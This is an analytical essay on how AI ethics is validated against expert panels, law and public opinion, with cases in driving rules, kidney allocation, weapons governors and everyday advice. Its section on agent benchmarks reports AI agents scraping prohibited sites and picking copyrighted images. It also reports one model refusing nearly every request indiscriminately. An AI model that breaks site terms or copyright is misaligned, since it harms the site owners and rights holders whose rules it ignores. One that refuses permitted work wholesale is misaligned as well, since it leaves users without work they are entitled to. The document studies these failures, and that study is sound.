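In *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models*, Goerger, McGinnis and Darken (2004) showed 182 infantry officers a simulation of soldiers attacking and defending a village. The officers had experience of urban warfare and knew the real training site on which the village was based. They marked the soldiers on sheets adapted from an army training manual, with 159 questions ranging from small subtasks to overall performance. The researchers varied the marking scale, which had seven points, five points or only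 "go" and "no-go", and told some officers that the soldiers were real.

The officers watched the same events, but their answers to 50 of the 159 questions were inconsistent with one another. Their marks also depended heavily on the scale they used. On the first overall question, with marks converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the two groups using a go/no-go scale averaged 0.92 and 0.82, while the four groups using finer scales averaged between 0.48 and 0.67. Part of this gap may be arithmetic, because an officer who thought the soldiers only just adequate would have to give 1 on the go/no-go scale but could give about 0.67 on a finer one. Even so, a validator could have made the simulation look much better by choosing the go/no-go scale.

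Goerger and colleagues also looked for bias in each officer's answers. Thirty per cent of the officers gave higher-level marks that didn't fit their marks for the parts, and 16 per cent stuck to their first impression almost regardless of what followed. Thirteen per cent left at least a fifth of the questions without a definite answer, and 3 per cent swung against their initial view. In all, 97 of the 182 officers showed at least one of these patterns. The number of biased officers didn't depend significantly on whether they thought the soldiers were real.

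Some of these officers may have been doing their job properly. One gave definite answers to only 16 questions because he thought the simulation didn't show enough to judge the rest. If he was right, withholding a definite answer was more accurate than giving a mark, as other officers did. Similarly, an officer whose overall mark is lower than the average of the parts may think that one failure was serious enough to outweigh several successes, just as a nurse would presumably fail a robot that forced a patient to swallow a pill, even if it had done nine other things well.

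### Training, scales and the removal of raters

When Goerger and colleagues removed the officers they had classed as biased, the average error against an answer key fell by about half. But the average mark on the first overall question also rose from 0.68 to 0.80, and several group averages changed from a fail to a pass. Anyone who removes raters after seeing their marks can change the result in this way, deliberately or not. Researchers should therefore fix and publish the rules for excluding experts before the marking starts, and report the results both with and without the excluded experts.

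The go/no-go scale gave more consistent and accurate ratings for whole tasks and scenarios, while the seven-point scale did better in moving from subtasks to tasks. The researchers recommend defining either the two ends of a scale or every point on it. Suppose nurses rate from 1 to 5 how hard a care robot pressed a patient to take medicine. The builders could define 1 as "did not mention the medicine again" and 5 as "prevented the patient from leaving", and let the nurses interpret the points between. If the builders also defined those points, for example 3 as "asked once more after an hour", they would leave less to interpretation but would have to decide in advance which differences matter.

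They also recommend training experts with examples of poor, fair and excellent performance, letting experts give more weight to the parts they consider most important, and using software that warns an expert whose overall mark doesn't fit the marks for the parts. Their experiment didn't test these proposals.

The results from philosophers are a reason not to expect too much from training people in general reasoning or asking them to think carefully. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that changing how the choices are presented or giving people feedback may work better. In ethics, the feedback could be about consistency. Software can point out that an expert has treated two similar patients differently without having to determine which decision was wrong.

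### Putting together a panel

The right number of experts depends on how divided their profession is. Suppose 70 per cent of nurses think that a care robot should come back later after a refusal. If the builders choose nurses at random, a majority of the panel will share this view with probability 0.78 for three nurses, 0.84 for five, 0.90 for nine and 0.95 for fifteen. If only 55 per cent of nurses hold it, the probability is only about 0.65 even for a panel of fifteen. A panel of three to five is therefore enough only for questions on which experts largely agree. Choosing whoever is available, rather than choosing at random, could bias a panel of any size.

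Adding experts doesn't remove an influence that affects them all. If fifteen ethics specialists all saw Switch first, and each had a 26 per cent chance of rating it the same as the other case, a majority would do so about 2 per cent of the time. If they all saw it second, and the chance was 56 per cent, a majority would do so about 68 per cent of the time. The builders could get opposite standards from equally large panels just by changing the order of the questions. They should randomise the order for each expert and divide the experts between two wordings. If the two groups disagree, the builders shouldn't use the case as a test yet.

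Experts should confer only after they have recorded their verdicts. Campbell and Bolton warn against validation by a "bunch of guys sitting around a table", and recommend giving every expert the same questionnaire or structured interview. They also advise builders to treat only what all the experts approved independently as evidence of validity, and to include people who had no part in developing the model. If a later discussion changes any verdicts, the builders should record why. A nurse who learns that she overlooked the patient's kidney disease has a better reason to change her verdict than one who gives in to the majority.

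Builders should also publish the disagreement that remains. A robot that departs from the answer "come back later" has done something much more questionable if all five nurses chose that answer than if only three did, and the answer key alone doesn't show how many chose it. Publishing each nurse's verdicts, without names if necessary, also lets others work out the human ceiling. Builders could easily repeat a few of the cases a month later and publish how many verdicts each nurse changed. If a nurse reverses four verdicts out of ten, the builders shouldn't fail a robot for disagreeing with her first set.

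## Tests of compliance with law and professional codes

Law seems the steadiest of the three sources because a statute's wording stays the same until a legislature amends it, whereas an expert's verdict can change with the order of the questions. But before engineers can test a car against an instruction to keep "a sufficient distance", they have to turn the instruction into conditions that the car can measure, and this step takes most of the judgement in a legal test.

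### From a rule to a test

Builders start by choosing which law to test against. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible jurisdictions, including those where the system operates, where its servers are and where its developer or user is. These can all differ. For example, a care robot in a Finnish home might run on servers in Ireland and use software developed in California. Builders also have to choose the relevant areas of law and how to interpret them, such as by the ordinary meaning of the words or the purpose behind them.

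Researchers then translate the law into formal rules. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll do this for German rules on dual carriageways in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020). They split each rule into a premise, which states when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which states what the driver must do. They then search the law for exceptions and build these into the premise. For example, German drivers may normally overtake only on the left, but they may pass on the right in an acceleration lane or when traffic is dense. The translated rule forbids passing on the right only if none of the exceptions holds. De Sanctis and colleagues used "unless" clauses for the same purpose in their care robot's rules.

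Esterle and colleagues write their traffic rules in linear temporal logic because passing another car takes time. This logic adds terms such as "always", "next" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". In it, a car passes another on the right if it is behind the other car until it is to that car's right, and then stays to its right until it is in front.

With the finished formula, engineers can run the machine in simulation and count its violations, install a monitor that blocks any action that would break the rule, or try to prove that the machine's design never breaks it.

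### Keeping a safe distance

Under the German road traffic regulations, a driver behind another vehicle "must, as a rule, keep a sufficient distance" to be able to "pull up safely even if it suddenly slows down or stops".

To turn this into a formula, let v be the speed of the following car and u the speed of the car ahead. Let a and b be the hardest braking that each can manage, and t the follower's reaction time. If the car ahead brakes, the follower travels vt before reacting and another v²/(2a) while braking. The car ahead travels u²/(2b) before it stops. The gap therefore has to exceed

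d = vt + v²/(2a) − u²/(2b).

*SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks driving decisions made by a language model, uses this formula. It builds traffic rules into the check because the model could misread rules given only in its instructions.

The regulations don't supply values for a, b or t. Esterle and colleagues point out that the hardest possible braking isn't clearly defined and may depend on the road surface. The choice makes a large difference. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) and, unless stated otherwise, can brake at 8 metres per second squared:

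| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| The follower reacts in 1 second | 30 m |
| The follower reacts in 1 second but can brake at only 6 m/s² | about 49 m |
| The follower reacts in 1 second and the car ahead stops dead | about 86 m |
| The follower reacts in 0.1 seconds | 3 m |

The third row uses the literal meaning of "suddenly stops", as when the car ahead hits a wall. The last row might describe an automated car that reacts very quickly. At motorway speed, it could follow three metres behind another car and still satisfy the formula. The formula doesn't determine whether "sufficient distance" assumes a human driver, so someone has to decide.

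The complete rule in temporal logic is that *always*, if another vehicle is ahead, the gap exceeds d. This drops the words "as a rule", which suggest that the law allows exceptions. If a van cuts in ten metres ahead, the car behind violates the formula at once, although its driver has done nothing wrong. A court would probably ask whether the driver then fell back within a reasonable time. Engineers could add that to the formula, but they would have to specify how many seconds are reasonable.

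### Formal rules and recorded drivers

Esterle and colleagues tested their formulas on recordings of human drivers at one merging point in Germany and another in China, assuming a reaction time of one second. The German drivers kept too small a distance about 8 per cent of the time, and the Chinese drivers about 4 per cent. At both sites, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind.

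These figures depend on how the law was translated as well as on how people drove. Esterle and colleagues found many more distance violations than an earlier study had, which they attribute to including a reaction time. They also had to fill gaps in the law. Drivers may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed, which German courts have interpreted as at least 10 kilometres per hour faster for trucks. The researchers applied this figure to cars because they had no other. They defined traffic as dense when a car has eight or more others within 20 metres. They judged both sites by German rules, so a "violation" in the Chinese recording may have been lawful in China.

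The researchers also used the recordings to find mistakes in their formulas. They suggest that a violation rate close to 100 per cent would probably mean that the formalisation was wrong. This is a sensible check, but it partly adjusts the legal standard to match what people do. If nearly every driver on some road broke the speed limit, a correct formalisation of that limit would appear to be wrong.

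### What a proof establishes

A proof can cover every situation that a model allows, so it can reveal faults that tests on a few thousand recorded journeys would miss. The distance formula has such a fault because it compares only the places where the two vehicles come to rest. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 20 metres behind an overloaded van travelling at 20 metres per second. The car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the van at only 3. With a one-second reaction time, the formula requires a gap of 19.6 metres, so the car complies. But if the van brakes as hard as it can, the car hits it after about 1.8 seconds, while both are still moving.

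An engineer trying to prove that the formula prevents collisions would run into this case and have to add a condition. According to Esterle and colleagues, Rizaldi and colleagues used a theorem prover to prove their own version of the safe-distance condition correct.

Other researchers use formal methods to design the driving itself or to examine a whole set of rules. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) calculates limits on each vehicle's free space so that the vehicles meet a given set of traffic rules. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) translates rules into timed automata, which are diagrams of a system's possible states with clocks attached. Engineers can run several rules in parallel to look for conflicts between them.

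German traffic law contains such a conflict. It gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way, but where a lane ends, it also requires drivers in the next lane to let others in alternately (the zip rule). Esterle and colleagues found that the regulations don't make the zip rule an exception to the right of way, so a car that has to satisfy both formulas may have no lawful move. The researchers leave it to lawmakers to clarify the regulations.

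Even a flawless proof depends on its assumptions. If the car ahead can brake harder than the model allows, the guarantee no longer holds. If the automated car's camera misses a motorcyclist, the software registers no vehicle ahead and treats the rule as satisfied. The proof also shows only that the machine conforms to the specification. Engineers could prove that one car always keeps the 30-metre gap and that another always keeps the 3-metre gap, and both proofs would be valid, but neither would show which gap the law requires. If the law itself is bad, as the laws on slavery were, a specification that translates it accurately will be bad too.

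### A governor for weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed constraining autonomous weapons by the laws of armed conflict and by rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force. His "ethical governor" checks each proposed action against these constraints and blocks any that would break them. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), explicit ethical rules are most commonly used to restrict a machine's choices, and the governor is one example.

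Some constraints suit this design. If an order forbids firing within 500 metres of a hospital, the governor needs a map and a distance. The duty to attack only combatants is harder to apply, because the governor has to identify who is a combatant. In a simulation, the engineers know who is a combatant because they put the people there. Success in a simulation would therefore show that the governor applies its rules to the facts it receives, but not that a weapon in a real town could establish those facts.

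The law also forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. To check this, the governor needs a way to weigh civilian lives against a target such as a bridge. The treaties don't specify how much weight to give each, so a programmer or commander has to decide. Charisi and colleagues observe that engineers can implement general terms only in a reduced form, preferably with a single clear interpretation. This reduction lets engineers examine the rules thoroughly before anyone uses the machine, which is an advantage for a weapon, but they are examining only one interpretation of "excessive".

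### Scoring AI agents on the law

Recent benchmarks test whether AI agents (language models that can use tools such as a web browser) comply with the law. These benchmarks simplify the law in much the same way as traffic formulas do.

*ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested six agents by asking them to scrape (automatically copy) the home pages of 1,895 popular websites. *ScrapeBench* classed 1,626 of the sites as prohibiting this in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors where they may go. When the instruction didn't mention the law, five of the agents almost never complied with the prohibitions, and the sixth complied 11 per cent of the time.

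An agent that refuses every request would comply perfectly, so the researchers also counted refusals on the 269 sites without an explicit prohibition. The difference between the two refusal rates shows how well someone tells the two kinds of site apart:

| Who, and under what instruction | Refused on prohibited sites | Refused on other sites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, given the text of the terms | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.4 points |
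| Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the text of the terms | 75.2% | 1.5% | 73.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, told to ignore the terms | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.2 points |
| People, with no mention of the law | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 points |
| People, with a strong legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% | 19.3 points |

Claude's near-perfect compliance when told to ignore the terms was almost entirely indiscriminate. The human participants, who decided whether to press a button, were cautious but not very good at telling the sites apart. In their abstract, Imperial and colleagues call human compliance "comparable" to the agents', but at 48.9 per cent it was far higher than any agent's with the plain instruction.

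Agents gave a reason for about 42 per cent of the violations the researchers sampled. In 70 per cent of these cases, the agent had found no restriction in robots.txt and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5 per cent, it had misread the terms as allowing scraping. This suggests poor legal reading more than defiance, although the unexplained violations may have had other causes.

The benchmark leaves out sites with conditional restrictions, where a lawyer would probably be most useful. The researchers also acknowledge that scraping isn't necessarily lawful just because a site's terms don't forbid it. A refusal they count as excessive could therefore occasionally be good advice.

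*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested agents on commercial tasks such as choosing a picture for a web page. Half of the 200 available images were under copyright and the rest were in the public domain. The two kinds looked alike, but an agent could check a picture's copyright notice in its metadata. Averaged across all conditions, the 11 models chose a copyrighted image in 27.6 to 48.6 per cent of runs, and people did so in 30.5 per cent. Picking at random would give 50 per cent, so the worst models were hardly better than chance. In about 45 per cent of the violations the researchers examined, the agent had never opened the metadata.

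A reminder to respect intellectual property brought people's violations close to zero, but even the best models still chose a copyrighted image about one time in ten. This is good evidence that the models often failed to do what they were told.

The evidence that the agents broke the law is weaker. The benchmark covers only American law, excludes fair use (a defence that permits some copying without permission) and labels every image as either compliant or restricted. Some agents assumed that the user already had the rights to pictures in the project folder, as a new employee might well assume. Whether the use infringed copyright would depend on whether the company had a licence, which the labels don't account for.

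*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on harmless-sounding requests that could lead them to break European law on matters such as data protection and discrimination. The models acted lawfully in 38.1 to 55.3 per cent of runs. The researchers discarded runs in which a model didn't call the necessary tool, which left only about 30 per cent of runs in one category. They would presumably have discarded a run in which a model stopped to ask whether it could lawfully share a customer's data, instead of giving the model credit.

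When Lichkovski and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the relevant legal text, its score hardly changed. In *ScrapeBench*, by contrast, the text of a website's terms made a large difference to several agents. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but one explanation is that website terms often explicitly prohibit scraping. A data protection regulation doesn't mention the particular customer, spreadsheet or tool the agent is dealing with, so the agent has to work out how the regulation applies.

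### The case for law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws, not just test whether they do. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique, summarises their argument that law is a more objective and democratic standard than "human values", which are hard to define in a society whose members disagree.

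Kolt and colleagues, who include O'Keefe, call the wider programme legal alignment. AI companies largely write the principles that their systems follow, and the public has little say. Laws in a democracy come from a process that people can watch, influence and reverse. Courts have also tested legal rules on real disputes, so the law is worked out in far more detail than a company's list of principles. It gives different duties to a doctor, a company director and a shop assistant, and has its own procedures for changing the rules. Kolt and colleagues present legal compliance as a "lower bound" on good conduct that other standards should supplement.

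The argument from legitimacy is a persuasive criticism of rules that companies write for themselves, but a legal test has only part of the law's legitimacy. German lawmakers adopted the words "sufficient distance" but not a one-second reaction time. Although a company that chooses 0.1 seconds can now call its rule law, it is again writing the rule itself.

### Where the law gives out

Compliance is a low standard for conduct that the law doesn't regulate. Most lying is legal, so a care robot could falsely tell a patient every evening that her daughter had phoned and probably pass every legal test. A pass means only that the testers found no violation, not that they approved of the robot's conduct.

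Elsewhere the law is vague, often for good reason. Words such as "reasonable" and "proportionate" let courts deal with cases that lawmakers didn't foresee. If engineers decide that a robot may reasonably repeat a request after 60 minutes, they gain a rule they can test but lose this flexibility. The robot will apply the same rule to a patient who is asleep after an hour and to one who has just changed her mind after ten minutes.

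Laws can also conflict across borders. One country might require a robot's maker to keep a record that another requires it to delete. *The Law-Following AI Framework* argues that such conflicts undermine the idea of law as a stable stand-in for a society's values. A maker can avoid some conflicts by testing a machine against one country's laws at a time, but then has to stop the machine, or its data, from crossing the border.

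Kolt and colleagues concede that law often reacts too late to new technology. The tests also go out of date. If a legislature repeals a rule, an old benchmark will still penalise machines for conduct that has become legal, so someone has to update the answer key as the law changes.

Many legal duties also assume a human. Some crimes require intent, and it isn't clear what would count as intent in a language model. Lawmakers have set other rules knowing that the police would enforce them only in part. Kolt and colleagues give the example of breaking the speed limit in a medical emergency, which the public tolerates. A car that never speeds would comply better than any human driver, but perhaps not in the way lawmakers wanted. Conduct that is harmless when one person does it may do damage when a million agents do it at once. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), Kolt adds that human law may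 be a poor target for agents that surpass people, and that such agents may come to shape the law that governs them.

### Interpretation and the return of the expert

Machines could avoid many of these problems by following the spirit of the law as well as its letter. *The Law-Following AI Framework* objects that they would then have to work out the moral purpose behind each rule, which would bring back the problem of aligning machines with human values.

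Interpreting the law involves some of the same judgements as deciding what is right. Deciding whether a self-driving car may exceed the speed limit to reach a hospital, for example, requires a judgement about what speed limits are for. But judges who look for a law's purpose also have to respect its wording and earlier decisions, so interpreting the law is a narrower task than deciding what is right.

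Legal validation relies on experts, whoever interprets the law. Esterle and colleagues say that legal experts still need to verify their analysis of the traffic rules. In *ScrapeBench*, a language model sorted the websites, and the researchers, two of whom are legal professionals, checked a sample and agreed with the model's labels on 97.9 per cent of the terms of service. That is reassuring about clear prohibitions, but for vague rules, builders need to know how often independent lawyers would agree with one another, which this check doesn't show.

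Professional codes depend on interpreters even more, because they tend to be short and general. A code might require engineers to put public safety first without specifying how much a safer bolt may cost. This is why McLaren's SIROCCO needed an ethics board's past decisions as well as the code.

Legal experts have one advantage over ethicists as a source of test answers. When lawyers disagree about what "substantially higher" means, a court can settle the question with an authority that both sides accept, as German courts did for trucks. Builders can then correct their test answers. But a court has to wait for someone to bring a case, usually after something has gone wrong, and until it rules, the builders are testing against a lawyer's prediction. They should therefore have several lawyers translate the rule independently, as they would with any other panel, and publish the readings they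 rejected along with the one they chose. If two lawyers read "sufficient distance" as 30 metres and a third reads it as 86, a car that keeps 40 metres complies only under the first reading.

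## The three sources compared in medicine, driving, war and everyday advice

Builders can compare law, public opinion and expert judgement by applying all three to the same question, much as they can compare lawyers' conflicting readings of a safe following distance. Four questions show how much the results can differ: who should receive a scarce kidney, whether a car may favour the young in an unavoidable crash, whether an army may kill civilians to save its own soldiers, and when someone may lie or break a promise.

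### Who should receive a scarce kidney

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney, but several sets often tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used lay people's judgements to break these ties.

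They first asked 100 people, recruited online, which attributes of patients a kidney allocation policy morally ought or ought not to consider. Age was listed 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. The counts were 53 and 5 for health problems linked to behaviour, such as drug use, and 44 and 9 for other health problems. Only 18 people said the policy should consider dependents, so they dropped that attribute. People had to think of the attributes themselves, and the instructions gave age as an example, so the counts partly reflect what came to mind.

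Another 289 people then chose between fictional patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had taken one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. From the choices, Freedman and colleagues estimated a score p for each type of patient, such that the chance of someone choosing patient i over patient j is

p_i / (p_i + p_j).

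A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and a 70-year-old who was otherwise the same scored 0.070, so the model predicts that about 93 per cent of people would give the kidney to the younger patient. If the 30-year-old drank heavily, their score fell to 0.103, and the predicted share fell to about 60 per cent.

In simulations of five years of matching, the ordinary algorithm found a kidney for about 62 per cent of patients of each type. When the lay scores were used to break ties, the overall rate hardly changed, but the most favoured type got a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Nearly all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Almost equal weights in the same order led to nearly the same matches, so for this purpose a builder needs to know only how the public ranks the patients.

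Even the ranking of patients may depend on the question. Freedman and colleagues' participants had to pick one of two patients. In a German survey, *Age as a Criterion for Setting Priorities in Health Care*, participants could reject the use of age altogether, and 50.7 per cent disagreed that younger patients should get preference for donor kidneys, while 39.3 per cent agreed. The two samples came from different countries, but the answers aren't necessarily inconsistent, because someone can oppose a rule that favours the young and still choose the 30-year-old when they can't abstain. Germans aged 18 to 29, who stood to gain from the preference, were more likely than older participants to support it.

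Some people may care about a patient's age only as a sign of prognosis. *Israeli Medical Experts' Knowledge, Attitudes, and Preferences in Allocating Donor Organs* summarises earlier research in which members of the public wanted to put the young first, partly because they expected them to have a better prognosis. People who favour the young only for that reason would presumably not choose a young patient with a poor prognosis over a healthy older one.

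Professionals may weigh moral principles differently from the public. Sypek, Howell and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare professional and community preferences in deceased donor kidney allocation*, presented 29 principles to a representative community sample of 1,237 people and to health professionals. According to a review by the medical ethicist Eline Bunnik, the community mostly ranked principles of equity highest, such as giving priority to the sickest or those who had waited longest. The professionals put more weight on getting the most benefit from each kidney, such as by giving better organs to the young or those with the best predicted survival.

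But the review, *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* (Bunnik, 2023), finds the evidence inconclusive overall, because in other studies it was the lay people who wanted to save the most lives. Professional training also doesn't explain every difference. In a British study, *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation*, 113 health professionals gave more weight than patients did to whether a candidate had dependents. Doctors know more than patients about tissue matching, but they don't obviously know more about how much dependents should matter.

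The sharpest conflict is over blame. Bunnik reports that lay people consistently want to hold a patient's "own fault", such as drinking or smoking, against them. She rejects this because addiction is a treatable illness with causes largely outside the patient's control, and because excluding people for it conflicts with their equal moral worth. She does accept a preference for younger patients, based on the "fair innings" argument that they have had less opportunity to live a normal lifespan.

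American law was more restrictive about the use of age. In 2011 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which allocates kidneys from deceased donors in the United States, proposed to distribute 80 per cent of them by age matching. Candidates within 15 years of the donor's age would have had priority, according to OPTN's *Kidney Committee Update*. In KFF Health News' *Kidney Sharing System May Change To Better Accomodate Older Patients*, a member of the responsible committee said it dropped the idea after hearing that it could be illegal age discrimination.

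The replacement still uses age, along with time on dialysis, earlier transplants and diabetes, to estimate how long each adult candidate would survive after a transplant. The fifth of candidates expected to survive longest get the best fifth of kidneys. *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act* (Eidelson, 2013) examines why this might be lawful when age matching might not. The Act lets a federally funded programme use age to reasonably approximate something it needs for its normal operation but can't practically measure. For example, the network's database lacked good measures of heart disease, for which age is a reasonable substitute. Eidelson's conclusions are tentative because courts had almost never applied this exception.

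On this reading, a programme may favour a young patient because she will probably live longer with the kidney, but not simply because she is young. Engineers therefore can't test for compliance just by counting the kidneys that go to people under 40. They also have to examine why the formula includes age and whether a better measure is now available.

The Act doesn't deal with drinking, and the instruction in another federal statute to distribute organs "equitably" is too general to settle the matter. But the network's practice is closer to Bunnik's view than to the public's. Temple (2025), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, lists the ten attributes in a planned points system, and past drinking isn't among them. One attribute does reward past conduct, by giving people who have donated an organ high priority if they later need a kidney. Perhaps the network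 will reward generosity but not punish drinking, a distinction that Freedman and colleagues' survey didn't test.

### Whether a car may favour the young

Visitors to the Moral Machine website strongly favoured the young, but Bigman and Gray found that this preference weakened when people could also choose equal treatment. When people had to choose between children and elderly people, 96.1 per cent wanted a self-driving car to save the children, compared with 22.2 per cent with that option. In a second survey, which reworded the equal option, 38.8 per cent chose to save the children and 61.1 per cent chose equality.

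Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, point out that "equality" could mean at least two things: the car could ignore people's ages and follow some other rule, such as staying in its lane, or it could choose at random. If people meant a random choice, a car facing one person on one side and three on the other would kill the three half the time. Almost nobody in Bigman and Gray's surveys wanted a car to save fewer people. So a programmer still couldn't tell from the 61 per cent's answer what the car should do.

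Germany has both expert guidance and a law on how autonomous vehicles should handle accidents. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the federal transport ministry ruled out any distinction between potential victims by personal features such as age or gender, but thought that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. A law of July 2021 requires autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If harm to human life is unavoidable, the system must not weigh lives further "on the basis of personal characteristics", in Paulo and colleagues' translation.

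In Germany, a car that swerves towards an old man *because* he is old would therefore fail validation against both expert judgement and law. It would pass against the Moral Machine data but fail against the majority view in Bigman and Gray's second survey, so the German rules may conflict with public opinion less than the Moral Machine data suggest.

The public gives a clearer answer than the law on whether a car should save the larger group. In the second survey, 81.6 per cent wanted the car to save more lives, even when they could choose to treat both groups equally. This passage of the 2021 law doesn't mention numbers, and the size of a group isn't a personal characteristic. But according to Paulo and colleagues, the prevailing view in German criminal law is that sacrificing one person to save others can't be justified, and can be excused only if the person who kills is saving their own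 life. That excuse doesn't cover a programmer, whose own life isn't at risk. Paulo and colleagues think that if the law forbids cars from making such choices, people will die whom a different rule would have saved, which seems a serious harm to accept in order to keep the law blameless.

The philosopher John Harris rejects this way of consulting the public. By Paulo and colleagues' account, he holds that majorities can be wrong and that quick clicks in something like a computer game don't amount to public morality, which people develop over generations through experience, art and argument. He also thinks the project doesn't take the law seriously enough. English judges needed long proceedings to decide whether doctors could separate conjoined twins in an operation that would kill the weaker one. Harris finds it naive to think programmers could settle comparable questions in advance.

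Paulo and colleagues reply that a preference isn't immoral just because it conflicts with current law. Legislatures can change the law, and public preferences may properly influence those changes as long as the result respects constitutional rights. Harris's cases also concerned particular emergencies, whereas regulators need a general rule for crashes that will recur. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine researchers, says the team never meant a poll to decide what cars ought to do. He regrets that citizens could not tell the German commission their preferences, especially where its specialists disagreed.

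Harris's objection succeeds against a builder who would treat the clicks as correct answers, but not against a legislature that wants to know what people think before it votes. Paulo and colleagues accept another limit. If 70 per cent of a population is elderly, a vote on whether cars should save the elderly or the young lets the majority decide against an identifiable minority. Preferences about age always carry this risk, but preferences about saving the larger group carry much less of it, because hardly anyone knows beforehand which group they will be in, and most people are more likely to be in the larger one.

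### Killing civilians to save soldiers

Two rules in the laws of war cover this question, and a system like Arkin's governor has to apply both. Distinction forbids soldiers to target civilians. Proportionality lets them attack a military target even if civilians will probably die, as long as the expected harm isn't excessive relative to the military advantage.

The number of soldiers saved therefore matters in some cases but not in others. Bombing a city to frighten its government into surrendering is illegal, even if it makes a bloody invasion unnecessary. But a general's attack on a gun that is shelling his troops may be legal, even if he expects it to kill a family living nearby. Lawyers must judge whether those deaths would be excessive, and they dispute how much extra risk soldiers must accept to spare civilians.

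Many ordinary people make exceptions even to the first rule. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which the United States could either continue a deadly ground invasion or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. A large share of respondents preferred the bomb, although they knew it would kill far more Iranian civilians than the invasion would kill American soldiers. Such an attack, meant to shock a government by killing its people, clearly violates distinction.

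A builder who used these answers as a standard would also be leaving out people who should have a say, because the sample included the people whose soldiers were in danger but not the people who lived in the city. The survey does provide good evidence that a government under pressure to end a war quickly may find many voters willing to support a crime.

Most philosophers of war would condemn the bombing too, but some disagree with the law about soldiers. The law gives soldiers on both sides the same permission to kill enemy combatants, whatever they are fighting for. In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan argues that morality does not give them equal permission. A soldier who defends his country against an unjust invasion has done nothing to lose his right to life, so the invaders wrong him if they kill him, even if they obey the laws of war. Michael Walzer, the best-known opponent of this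 view, defends the moral equality of soldiers.

McMahan's argument could also weaken the protection of civilians. If soldiers lose their immunity because they are responsible for an unjust threat, a civilian who did a great deal to bring about the war might lose some moral protection too. But McMahan has a moral reason for not writing this into law, even though the law then differs from what he thinks morality requires. Nearly every government believes, or claims, that its cause is just, so both sides would use a permission to kill guilty civilians, and many innocent people would die.

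In a later survey, Sagan and Valentino found that many Americans also judge soldiers partly by the justice of their cause. On this point the public is closer to McMahan than to the law, but on bombing cities many people are further from McMahan than the law is.

It would be very hard to validate a weapon against McMahan's standard, because the software would need a judgement about whether the war was just, and that judgement would come from the weapon's owners. Engineers can test a system like Arkin's governor against the law without settling that question, at least for rules as definite as distinction. But a system that passes could still be used in an unjust invasion.

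### Lies and promises

Suppose a woman has promised to go to a friend's dinner, no longer wants to, and asks a language model whether she can say she is ill. The law offers almost no guidance. It punishes lies in special settings, such as court testimony or a scheme to get someone's money. English courts generally enforce a promise only if it is in a formal deed or the other person gives something in return, and they presume that friends don't intend their social plans to be legally binding.

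How much the law covers depends on the speaker's role. In Truth-Teller's dilemmas, Victor is a lawyer, and lawyers' professional codes cover competence and honesty towards clients. Terry coaches children's baseball, so the league's age limit may be the only written rule that applies to him.

The public seems to agree about most everyday conduct. Delphi matched crowdworkers' verdicts about 92 per cent of the time, which puts a rough limit on how much the workers disagreed, because disagreement among them would cap the score any model could reach. If each verdict came from one worker chosen at random, then on average at least about 92 per cent of workers must have shared the majority view. If several workers voted on each verdict, individuals could have disagreed more often.

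The figure covers a range of everyday situations, many of them easy. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to break a promise for no reason. But people who ask for advice usually have a reason, and the woman might be exhausted or expect to meet her former husband at the dinner. Agreement may be much lower when such details are included. To find out, researchers would have to survey people about the dilemmas that users bring to a model, rather than about lying and promise-keeping in general.

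It is also unclear who the experts would be. Nurses have seen many patients refuse medicine, but no profession has comparable experience of being someone's friend. Philosophers have studied lying closely and still disagree about it in theory. Kant held that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding, while a utilitarian would lie. Both might still give the woman the same advice, since an honest apology would probably serve her better than an invented illness.

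For everyday advice, public opinion is probably the best available standard, especially on matters of convention such as how late one can politely cancel. The main danger is mistaking a common practice for an acceptable one. If most people tell small lies to get out of dinners with friends and see no harm in it, a model that matches their views will recommend lying. An ethicist could at least ask whether the friend would mind if she found out.

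### The sources side by side

| Domain | Source | Coverage | Agreement within the source | Main error | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | Public | Any attribute in the survey | Divided on age, firmer on blame | Blaming patients for illness | Breaking ties |
| Kidneys | Experts | Medical facts, need and benefit | Unsettled on need against benefit | Passing off values as medical facts | Choosing the main criteria |
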